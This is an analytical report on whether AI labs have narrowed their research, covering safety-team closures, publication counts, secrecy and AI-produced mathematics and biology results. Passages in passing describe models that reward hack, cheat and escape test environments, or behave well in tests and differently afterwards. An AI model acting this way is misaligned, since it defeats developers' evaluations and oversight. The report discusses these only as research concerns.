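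Pre-deployment research is the study of a model before release, and post-deployment research is the study of its effects once people use it. Companies' safety papers have increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while academics have come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias.

The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with eight high-risk areas. About 4% of corporate papers matched, compared with 6% of academic ones. Only six corporate papers concerned behavioural effects such as persuasion, and none in either group studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployment. They blame commercial incentives, but also a largely non-commercial cause, the belief common among safety researchers that the greatest danger is a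 future catastrophe caused by the model itself.

Their counts by area make the commercial explanation look weaker. In the figures below, each institution is credited only for its share of a paper's authors, and percentages are out of all generative AI papers from that institution's group.

| Area | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
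| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and audits | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behavioural effects | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Any of these areas | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

To match the universities' share, the five companies would have needed about 26 more papers in just over five years, or about one more per company per year. The whole gap comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two areas, the companies would be slightly ahead, at about 3.5% to 3.2%. Universities have medical schools and political scientists, which may explain their lead in both areas better than the companies' commercial focus does. The companies' share of papers on accuracy, which customers care about, was twice as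 large as the universities'. The companies were slightly behind on behavioural effects, but one more paper would have put them ahead.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety overall, 16% compared with 12% at universities. The total of 9,439 papers is exactly the 8,261 listed as "all generative AI" plus the 1,178 safety papers, so the researchers either counted the safety papers twice or excluded them from the larger category. Companies have the higher share either way, 17.8% to 13.0% in the first case and 15.1% to 11.5% in the second, before any adjustment for authorship.

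Comparing companies with universities is generous to the companies, though, because only they can see how millions of people use their products. This should make persuasion and dependence much easier for them to study. If they had no reason to avoid these subjects, one would expect them to publish far more than universities, but they publish about the same amount. Academics may publish little because they lack the data. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records could reveal bias or manipulation and expose a company to lawsuits, and this risk may be why companies publish little.

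The labs may also do this research without publishing it. Companies widely use filters and moderation to block harmful content, but only four papers in the dataset dealt with either. The study also left out system cards, the reports labs issue with new models, which describe many of the labs' tests.

The keyword search is also crude. It counted "reward hacking" as a behavioural effect, although the term describes a model exploiting flaws in how its developers score it, not an effect on users. Six is therefore probably too high a count of corporate papers on harm to users. The study classified only about two-fifths of the papers in the eight areas as safety research, and only 18% of those on finance, so the 4% figure is certainly too high for safety research in high-risk areas.

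### When ethics research touches the product

Publication counts don't measure how companies respond when their researchers criticise something they want to sell. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google's managers told them to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru set conditions for complying, and in December the company announced that it had accepted her resignation, though Gebru says it fired her.

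In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. It continued its ethics research under a new leader, Marian Croak.

Google's managers said that the paper had ignored relevant research, so commercial interest may not have been their only reason. But a shortage of compute can't explain the dispute, since a critical review of other people's work needs almost none. Google was already using language models to improve its search engine at the time, two years before ChatGPT started a race to sell them.

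Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI. They may well have become more effective, because people who work alongside a product team can fix faults before release, but they were also less likely to study whether Meta should build the product at all.

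### OpenAI's small policy teams

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied how well the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to continue his work with fewer constraints. Limits on what he could publish were one of his reasons, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI disbanded the team and divided its work among other teams.

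Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She had joined in 2021 to help write safety rules for businesses using OpenAI's models, and later worked on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI could be sentient. This research was inexpensive, but much of it was not aimed at developing a product.

In May 2026 Campbell testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Members of the disbanded teams could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. Under cross-examination she agreed that developing commercial AI products required a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily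 needed to achieve the mission".

Zico Kolter, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board, testified for OpenAI that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that he had not seen it put profit first, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

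Kolter's figure covers a much wider group than an earlier one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He described them as "individually giving up". Kolter's figure, given almost two years later, includes people who build guardrails, write rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse, so OpenAI's safety staff could have grown considerably even as the number studying future systems fell. Some of the people Kokotajlo knew had also moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

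The Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of lost research. It had little in common with Superalignment, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it that team's successor. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had seven employees when the company closed it in early 2026. Data Phoenix reported that a spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left within months.

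These closures seem to have happened mainly because nobody who ran a product needed the work, rather than to save chips. Policy research needs very few chips, and OpenAI didn't dismiss the seven people, which would hardly have affected its budget anyway. Some of the work could also have restricted the company, since a team that studies whether OpenAI is ready for more powerful AI may conclude that it isn't.

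### Testing survives, under pressure

Labs find it much harder to give up testing models before release. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to look for catastrophic risks in new models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But that team was unstable too. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 to work on healthcare applications. By then OpenAI had spread preparedness work over several teams and made a staff committee responsible for decisions about risk.

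In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the previous month (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI continues to test its models, but how thoroughly it tests them matters more. Competition gives a lab reason to keep its testers but also to rush them. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, according to Obsolete. A spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions weren't very fair. That month OpenAI also revised its rules for handling catastrophic risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but noticed that it dropped a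 promise to test versions of models that had been further trained to be good at dangerous tasks.

Under the new rules, OpenAI also no longer tracks persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and instead deals with it through its usage policies and rules for models' behaviour. This change moved an effect on users out of the programme that could delay a release, so it supports Strauss and colleagues' concern more directly than their counts of papers do.

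In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a launch.

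Several other people with safety or ethics roles left that summer, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left too. Axios' sources described a wider effort by Greg Brockman to replace weak leaders and catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. The departures are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI singled out safety for cuts.

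### Users in distress and the effects on jobs

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people who seem emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company worked with mental health specialists to improve the model's answers and published the results.

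No outside researcher could have made that estimate, which shows how much companies can learn about their users when they choose to. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to make it, because the family of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company two months earlier. Lawsuits can discourage research by making the results risky to publish, but they can also make it too risky for a company to skip the research. Vallone left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. OpenAI has continued to work on the safety of vulnerable users, and in October 2026 it announced new protections for teenagers.

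Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September, had told colleagues its economics team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Cunningham had helped write a large study of how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered in a memo that a company that deploys AI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI also said it had expanded its economic research.

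Cunningham complained about which results the company wanted to publish, not about a lack of funding. A team can grow while avoiding the question of whether AI will destroy jobs, and readers could not detect the change from its headcount or number of papers. Anthropic, which has much the same business, launched its economic index in 2025, so a lab can find reasons to publish such research. But the lab still chooses what to measure. Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with Claude at first covered only people using the company's own app, leaving out businesses that built products on the model.

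### The case for working on real models

In their reply to Jan Leike in May 2024, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that nobody had a proven plan for reaching artificial general intelligence safely, and that OpenAI would learn most by observing real systems, testing them rigorously and adjusting its safeguards. They also promised to continue research on longer timescales.

There are good scientific reasons to do less theoretical safety research. Theorists who write about a system before it exists may prepare for the wrong one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was long one of the main supporters of research on mathematical theories of how intelligent agents behave. Delaney and colleagues note that it moved away from this work after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The institute had no product to sell, so disappointing results can explain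 some of the decline in theory without commercial pressure.

Research on current models has also produced methods that work. Goldman points out that some of the best ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons came from people trying to work out how to control future systems. The labs' larger safety programmes of 2025 and 2026 continue in this direction by training models to misbehave and trying to detect it, monitoring agents as they work, and looking inside networks for signs of deception. Superalignment's founders had planned much of this, and researchers can now do it with models that actually cheat and escape.

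The main weakness of testing is that it covers only a limited number of situations, while a released model is used in many more. Delaney and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Safety by design aims for stronger guarantees, such as a mathematical proof that a system's risk is below a set limit. Labs have little reason to pay for it while deep learning keeps improving their products. The British government had committed £59 million to one version by 2024.

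Altman and Brockman's method also requires a lab to survive its mistakes and learn from them. A lab can reasonably expect to do this when a chatbot gives a few users bad advice before its developers correct it, but less so when a model can break out of its test environment, because the first failure may happen outside the lab.

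## What do publication records show about the breadth of research?

Safety papers are a small part of what AI researchers publish. Several groups have sorted much larger collections of papers by topic to find out whether the field as a whole has narrowed and whether companies study fewer subjects than universities. Klinger and colleagues address both questions most directly.

### Sorting papers into topics

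Klinger and colleagues started with everything on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has reviewed them. By August 2020 it held 1.84 million articles, about 89,000 of which were in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning. To find AI papers in other categories, the researchers identified technical terms that were unusually common in those four, then added papers that used the terms heavily. Of the AI papers on the site, 94% date from after 2012.

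The researchers then sorted the papers by subject using a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. One group included "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and another included "ads", "click" and "revenue". The model produced 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. Most papers mix subjects, so the model divides each one among several topics.

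The researchers measured diversity in three ways, each with three settings. The first two were balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, which also accounts for how different the topics are. The third, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the differences between topics regardless of how many papers each one has. A field in which nearly everyone studied language models would still score well on this measure if a few people worked on very different subjects.

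By the first two measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, but the increase stopped in about 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with another topic model, and with equal samples of 1,000 papers a year. Diversity generally rose and then stalled in these versions too, and in some it fell slightly. The researchers call this "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing", but "stagnation" describes most of their measures more accurately.

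The diversity of AI research rose as deep learning became dominant. Researchers were applying the same technique to many new subjects, so a dominant method can broaden a field before it narrows it. Research on computer vision and language grew fastest, while older methods based on logical rules declined. Robotics also made up a growing share of AI papers in the years before OpenAI closed its first robotics team.

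### When did the field stop broadening?

A second study, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026), gives a different date. It sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics and measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every topic has the same share of papers and approaches 1 when a single topic has nearly all of them. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise.

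Klinger and colleagues found that research became more diverse from 2012 to 2017, while Zhou and colleagues found that it became more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless present their result as agreeing with the earlier study.

The choice of papers may explain the conflict. The habit of posting papers on arXiv spread from one group of researchers to another. When computer vision researchers took it up, for instance, the site gained topics that people had been studying all along. Taking equal samples from each year doesn't correct for this, because the mix of people posting has still changed. Conferences and journals give a steadier record than arXiv does.

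The second study has its own weakness, because its topics are much broader. Two of the largest, "classification" and "feature extraction", are techniques that researchers use on data as different as X-rays and spam. If many researchers adopt the same technique for different purposes, a model with 150 topics may group their work together, making the field appear to have narrowed.

Neither study suggests that AI research was still broadening by the end of the 2010s. Both sets of data end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the rush to sell chatbots can't have caused the change. Deep learning's success is a more likely cause, though companies were already making money from it in search, advertising and translation.

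### Are companies narrower than universities?

Klinger and colleagues compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. A larger collection usually contains more topics, so they drew random samples of 1,000 post-2015 papers from each group and repeated this 30 times for each measure. On average, company research was less diverse by all three measures and with every setting.

Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising, computer code and the chips used for deep learning. Researchers outside companies focused more on medical scans, epidemics, and the legal and ethical effects of AI. Most of this fits what technology companies were selling at the time. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing programs, is an exception, because companies were over-represented there but had few products based on it.

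The difference becomes less certain when one looks at individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues took 188 that had published at least 75 AI papers and estimated this equation for 2018 to 2020:

diversity = a + b × company + c × log(number of papers) + d × year + error

"Company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so a negative b means companies do narrower research than other organisations that publish the same number of papers. The researchers estimated b in 18 ways, using nine versions of the diversity measures and two versions of the equation. Fifteen of the estimates are negative.

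Most of the 18 estimates are also weak. Only five have a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) beyond about 1.96 in either direction, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Yet the study's table puts at least one star beside every estimate, which according to its key means a probability below 10% of getting such a result by chance. Eleven shouldn't have a star, including one with a t-value of −0.15, for which the probability is about 88%.

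Nine of the eighteen estimates of b are hard to interpret for a further reason. They come from a version of the equation that gives each organisation its own constant, to allow for anything unusual about it. But Google was a company in all three years, so its constant already includes any effect of being a company, and an ordinary regression can't separate that effect from the rest of the constant. The t-values of the other nine are as follows.

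| Measure | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | −0.99 | −1.79 | −1.67 |
| Weitzman | 0.69 | −0.15 | −4.41 |
| Rao–Stirling | −1.28 | −0.32 | −3.66 |

Eight of the nine estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant. A typical company's research may therefore have been slightly narrower than that of a university with similar output, or no narrower. The number of papers an organisation publishes predicts its breadth much more reliably, with t-values between about 10 and 67.

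Companies look clearly narrower than universities as a group, but the difference between individual organisations is very uncertain. This may be because companies chose the same subjects as one another, while universities spread out over different ones. Each company could then be as broad as a university, even though companies as a group covered less.

The estimates of change over time are even weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Diversity within organisations rose from year to year in 15 of 18 cases, but only two of the estimates are statistically significant. If the rise was real, organisations were adding subjects while the diversity of the field as a whole stayed the same. They may have been adding the same subjects as each other, or the narrower organisations may have been producing a growing share of the papers.

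Some universities also had narrow research portfolios. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations in the study, alongside Google and Microsoft. The estimates adjust for the number of papers each organisation published, so these universities were narrow for their output and may still have covered more topics than a small college. The margins of error are wide.

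All four universities were among those that worked most with companies. Companies may have drawn them towards deep learning by offering data and compute, or the strongest universities and the richest companies may have recognised the same promising method. The study can't separate these explanations.

Companies could also have influenced researchers who never worked with them. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues controlled for a paper's age, subject and other factors, company papers still received roughly twice as many. Other researchers were clearly reading this work, but the citations don't show whether it changed what they studied.

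### Industry's share has slipped

More recent studies count how many papers companies help to write or pay for, but don't measure how diverse the papers are. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. When they checked 160 papers by hand, the model had classified the authors' affiliations correctly in 96% of cases. The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen noticeably.

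Coakley and colleagues also write that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they cite shows only percentages. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than 45%. If the share had gone from 30% to 20%, for example, the number would still have risen by about a fifth.

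Theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but their number grew about sixfold, from roughly 120 to 720, so it would be misleading to read the falling share as a drop in theoretical output.

Funding records show a similar pattern. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for companies among the funders acknowledged in papers at ten conferences. Companies had funded 4% of the papers in 2016 and 11% in 2020, but 9% in 2022. These figures are lower than those based on affiliation, probably in part because researchers rarely list their own employer as a funder. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied.

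Companies may be publishing elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large technology companies now rely more on their own channels, as OpenAI and the French lab Mistral mostly do. A company that announces its results on its own website doesn't have to satisfy reviewers or wait for a conference.

Preprints, papers that researchers post online themselves, partly support this idea. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted AI preprints according to where their authors worked. The table leaves out the roughly three in ten preprints that had no clear affiliation.

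| Authors | 2022 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 6,358 (61%) | 15,027 (64%) | 2.4 times |
| Industry only | 822 (8%) | 1,902 (8%) | 2.3 times |
| Both | 3,186 (31%) | 6,412 (27%) | 2.0 times |

The number of preprints involving industry more than doubled from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, to 2024, though their share fell from 39% to 36%. The decline came entirely from joint work with academics, as papers written by companies alone grew as fast as the field. Companies may have avoided academic co-authors, who need to publish, in order to protect their methods, but universities may also have gained many new researchers with no ties to industry.

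The decline in industry's share began before ChatGPT, so the chatbot race can't have started it. Rapid growth in publishing elsewhere explains at least some of it. Klinger and colleagues found that the share of the 15 most active companies fell from 2019, after peaking at about a quarter of AI papers, and attributed this to other people publishing more. These counts also don't separate the frontier labs from the rest of industry, which includes chip makers, car-parts suppliers and small start-ups, so a drop in publishing by OpenAI or Google DeepMind could easily go unnoticed.

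### Google DeepMind's publication rules

A lab's own researchers provide better evidence about it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish by vetting papers more strictly and holding back "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing.

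Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the lab told the newspaper that the lab still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes would spare researchers from spending time on papers it would later refuse to release. These statements are consistent with the researchers' account, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the most valuable ones.

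Google has good reason to be careful about what it publishes. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that this kind of spillover to rivals is associated with less corporate publishing.

Klinger and colleagues gave several reasons why technology companies had published so openly despite this risk. Papers helped them recruit, and a method was of limited use to anyone without the company's data and computers. The largest companies also worked in neighbouring markets and didn't compete much with each other. That last reason largely stopped applying once Google, Meta and OpenAI were all offering chatbots, and well-funded rivals now also have the computers to use published methods.

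Even a short delay can make a lab look less productive. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew by 36% between 2023 and 2024. Suppose a lab's research grows at that rate and the lab delays every paper by six months. At any moment it is publishing the work of six months earlier, when it was producing less:

reduction = 1 − 1 ÷ √1.36 ≈ 14%

A comparison with labs that publish immediately would show this lab falling behind by 14%, even though it hadn't stopped any research. The effect could be larger, because if another group publishes the same idea during the six-month delay, the paper may no longer be new enough for a conference and the lab may never release it.

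The rules probably also change the mix of papers. They apply to generative AI, the work closest to Gemini, and mostly don't affect papers on subjects such as fusion or genomics. Google DeepMind's publications could therefore look broader after 2025 even as its researchers moved to Gemini.

### Telling secrecy from abandonment

Two labs with very different research can produce the same publication record. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, half of them on language models, and publishes papers on 60% of its projects. The next two columns show two possible changes at the lab.

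| | At first | It publishes less of everything | It narrows, and hides its language-model work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model projects | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Share published | 60% | 24% | 15% |
| Language-model papers | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Other projects | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Share published | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| Other papers | 30 | 12 | 12 |

In both cases the lab publishes 24 papers, half of them on language models. The lab has kept every line of research in the first case, but in the second it has ended three-fifths of its work on other subjects. No analysis of the papers could detect that cut.

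Klinger and colleagues expected companies to withhold mainly applied results, which would mean company research was even narrower than their figures suggest. That assumption was reasonable enough in 2020, when most companies published freely. It is harder to rely on now, because nobody outside the labs knows how much they withhold or from which subjects.

Companies have become more secretive about their models. A study described in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that the industry withholds key information. The companies are still selling these models, so at least some of the work they no longer disclose is continuing.

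Since 2018, industry papers have usually described their experiments in more detail than academic papers. But at all five conferences in 2024, academic papers were more likely to share their code, while industry papers were more likely to explain how they had divided their data for training and testing, which reveals much less. Coakley and colleagues suspect that companies now publish mainly work that no longer offers a competitive advantage.

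The most useful next step would be to break down the fall in industry's share by subject. Secrecy should reduce papers on language models and coding first, because those results are worth most to rivals. If labs are abandoning research, papers should decline fastest in subjects far from their products, where they have little to hide. A lab could be doing both, so researchers would also need to compare its papers with other records.

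| Record | If the lab is hiding the research | If the lab has ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of earlier papers | Stay, but stop publishing | Change subject, or publish on it elsewhere |
| Job postings | Still ask for specialists | Stop asking for them |
| Patent applications | Continue | Stop |
| Products | Gain abilities that no paper explains | Gain none in that subject |
| Later papers | Describe experiments that are months or years old | Don't appear |
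| Compute records | Show steady use | Show a fall |

Each type of record has gaps. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after a company files them, and many AI methods never reach a patent office. A researcher who stays at a lab and publishes nothing may still be working on the old subject in secret, or may have been openly reassigned to a new one. Compute records would settle most cases, but the labs keep them private.

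The records can still be informative when used together. Papers, staff moves and the team leader's account all show that OpenAI's robot-hand research ended. When the company later returned to robotics, the new work was visible in its job postings but not in its papers.

A lab could provide better evidence of its research breadth without revealing its methods. Google DeepMind already reviews papers before release, so it could report how many papers its researchers submitted in each broad subject, how many it delayed and how many it refused. If submissions on a subject held steady while refusals rose, the lab would be keeping the work secret. If submissions fell, the research would probably have shrunk, unless researchers had stopped writing papers they expected the lab to refuse.

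## Has the research been lost, or has it moved?

Even when a lab has clearly ended a line of research, the field may not have lost it. Researchers who leave often continue to work on the same questions elsewhere, and the lab may return to the subject in a different form. The labs can also argue that their general models now do work that once needed a specialised program.

### One model, many subjects

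AlphaGo and AlphaFold were each built for one task, playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. General models such as Claude and Gemini can work on both number theory and DNA. A lab that puts nearly all its resources into one general model may therefore study more subjects than it did when each subject had its own team. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason when it broke up the AlphaFold team and turned to general systems for scientists.

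The argument concerns breadth of application, the number of subjects a lab's methods reach. Breadth of method, the number of techniques the lab develops, can fall at the same time. Suppose one lab uses five methods on one subject each, while another uses one method on 20 subjects. Each method has a 30% chance of failing completely, independently of the others.

| | Five methods | One method |
|---|---|---|
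| Subjects studied | 5 | 20 |
| Subjects in which the lab can expect to succeed | 3.5 | 14 |
| Chance of succeeding in none | 0.2% | 30% |

The lab with one method can expect four times as many successes, but is also far more likely to have none. A company might sensibly take that risk, but if every lab chooses the same method, the whole field has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

The example assumes that one method really can handle 20 subjects. Results from 2026 allow a partial test.

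### The test in mathematics

The best support for the argument comes from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In August, Anthropic published a new result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Someone had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about those zeros. Claude failed, and Anthropic called the result "the unintended byproduct of that original request".

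On 20 November Alpöge, again working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI released in September.

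Google's results covered other branches of the subject. On 25 November the company posted six papers by Cogentic, a system that coordinates several agents running on Gemini 4. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) lists number theory, cryptography, game theory and computational complexity among their fields. One paper concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The best fast method for finding an approximate equilibrium had an error of about a third, and Cogentic found one with an error of a fifth. Another paper makes progress on a 1964 conjecture about reconstructing a network from its parts.

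A week later Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts what class groups look like on average. These groups measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number splits into primes in only one way. The proof shows that for one family of number systems, the average size of one part of the group approaches exactly 2, as predicted. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University, guided Cogentic and used a separate mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. Google's approach was therefore less uniform than "one model" suggests, although Gemini did the underlying work.

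Few of these results have any direct commercial use. One of Google's papers proves a new bound on the speed of a method for factoring large numbers, a problem on which much encryption depends, and improves on a bound that had stood since 1992. But 杨 (2026) points out in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文* that the method would not make factoring faster on any real computer. A constant in the exponent of its running-time formula is more than 50 times larger than for the method people use in practice. By the formula alone, factoring a 2,048-bit number this way would take longer than trying every possible factor in turn.

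Google didn't publish a press release or blog post about the six papers, so it gained less publicity than it could have. Anthropic's proof made news around the world, but Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced it the day after the company's stock-market debut. That was too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. He also released the proof in a form that almost nobody could read, which would be an odd choice for a marketing campaign. The likely commercial benefit is indirect, since businesses may trust a model with difficult work after it has solved a famous problem.

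These results look more like by-products of building a better general model than signs of a large mathematics research programme. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Williams, even though it had chosen not to put extra effort into mathematical research. A lab's list of discoveries can therefore grow much faster than the staff and compute it assigns to new subjects. Under this report's definition of a portfolio, hundreds of theorems from one model may count as a single line of research.

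Mathematics may also make general models look more capable than they are in other fields. A computer can check a proof, just as it can score a game, so a model can practise without waiting for results from the physical world. Williams raises the possibility that the ability needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Other mathematicians will also gain less from a proof they can't follow. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge admitted to making the proof longer than necessary as a joke. A version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. The shorter version is a more promising place to look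 for new ideas. Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they would have a second proof of the theorem, which may contain different ideas.

### The test in biology

Biology is a harder test because researchers have to confirm a model's proposals in the laboratory. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic formed a group to do fundamental biology with Claude, and it has since built its own laboratory. The group reported its first results in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026). CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA that biologists first noticed in bacteria and later turned into a gene-editing tool. The researchers had about 950 agents search a huge DNA database, and the agents found an unfamiliar set of enzymes beside a similar pattern. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered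 a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), the researchers don't know what the enzymes do or whether they will be useful.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the novelty of the discovery. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had shared its unpublished work with Claude, and the new finding matched it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

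If Anthropic's account is right, Claude independently found in 21 hours something specialists had also noticed, which is impressive. But a university team was already studying these enzymes, so the discovery is weak evidence that Anthropic explored a subject nobody else would have. Other academic groups do similar searches. Feng Zhang's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, looked for relatives of CRISPR by starting with the part of its best-known protein that binds to a guide molecule, as MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* explains.

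Anthropic's biology also has a clearer commercial purpose than its mathematics. The company sells Claude Science, and its head of sales strategy for the life sciences told customers Claude can now "run the work", according to R&D World. An enzyme nobody understands won't bring in revenue soon, but a public demonstration may help sell the tool that found it.

Anthropic's protein experiments best illustrate the difference between the two kinds of breadth. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude tried to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. It succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and 22–35% of its individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project.

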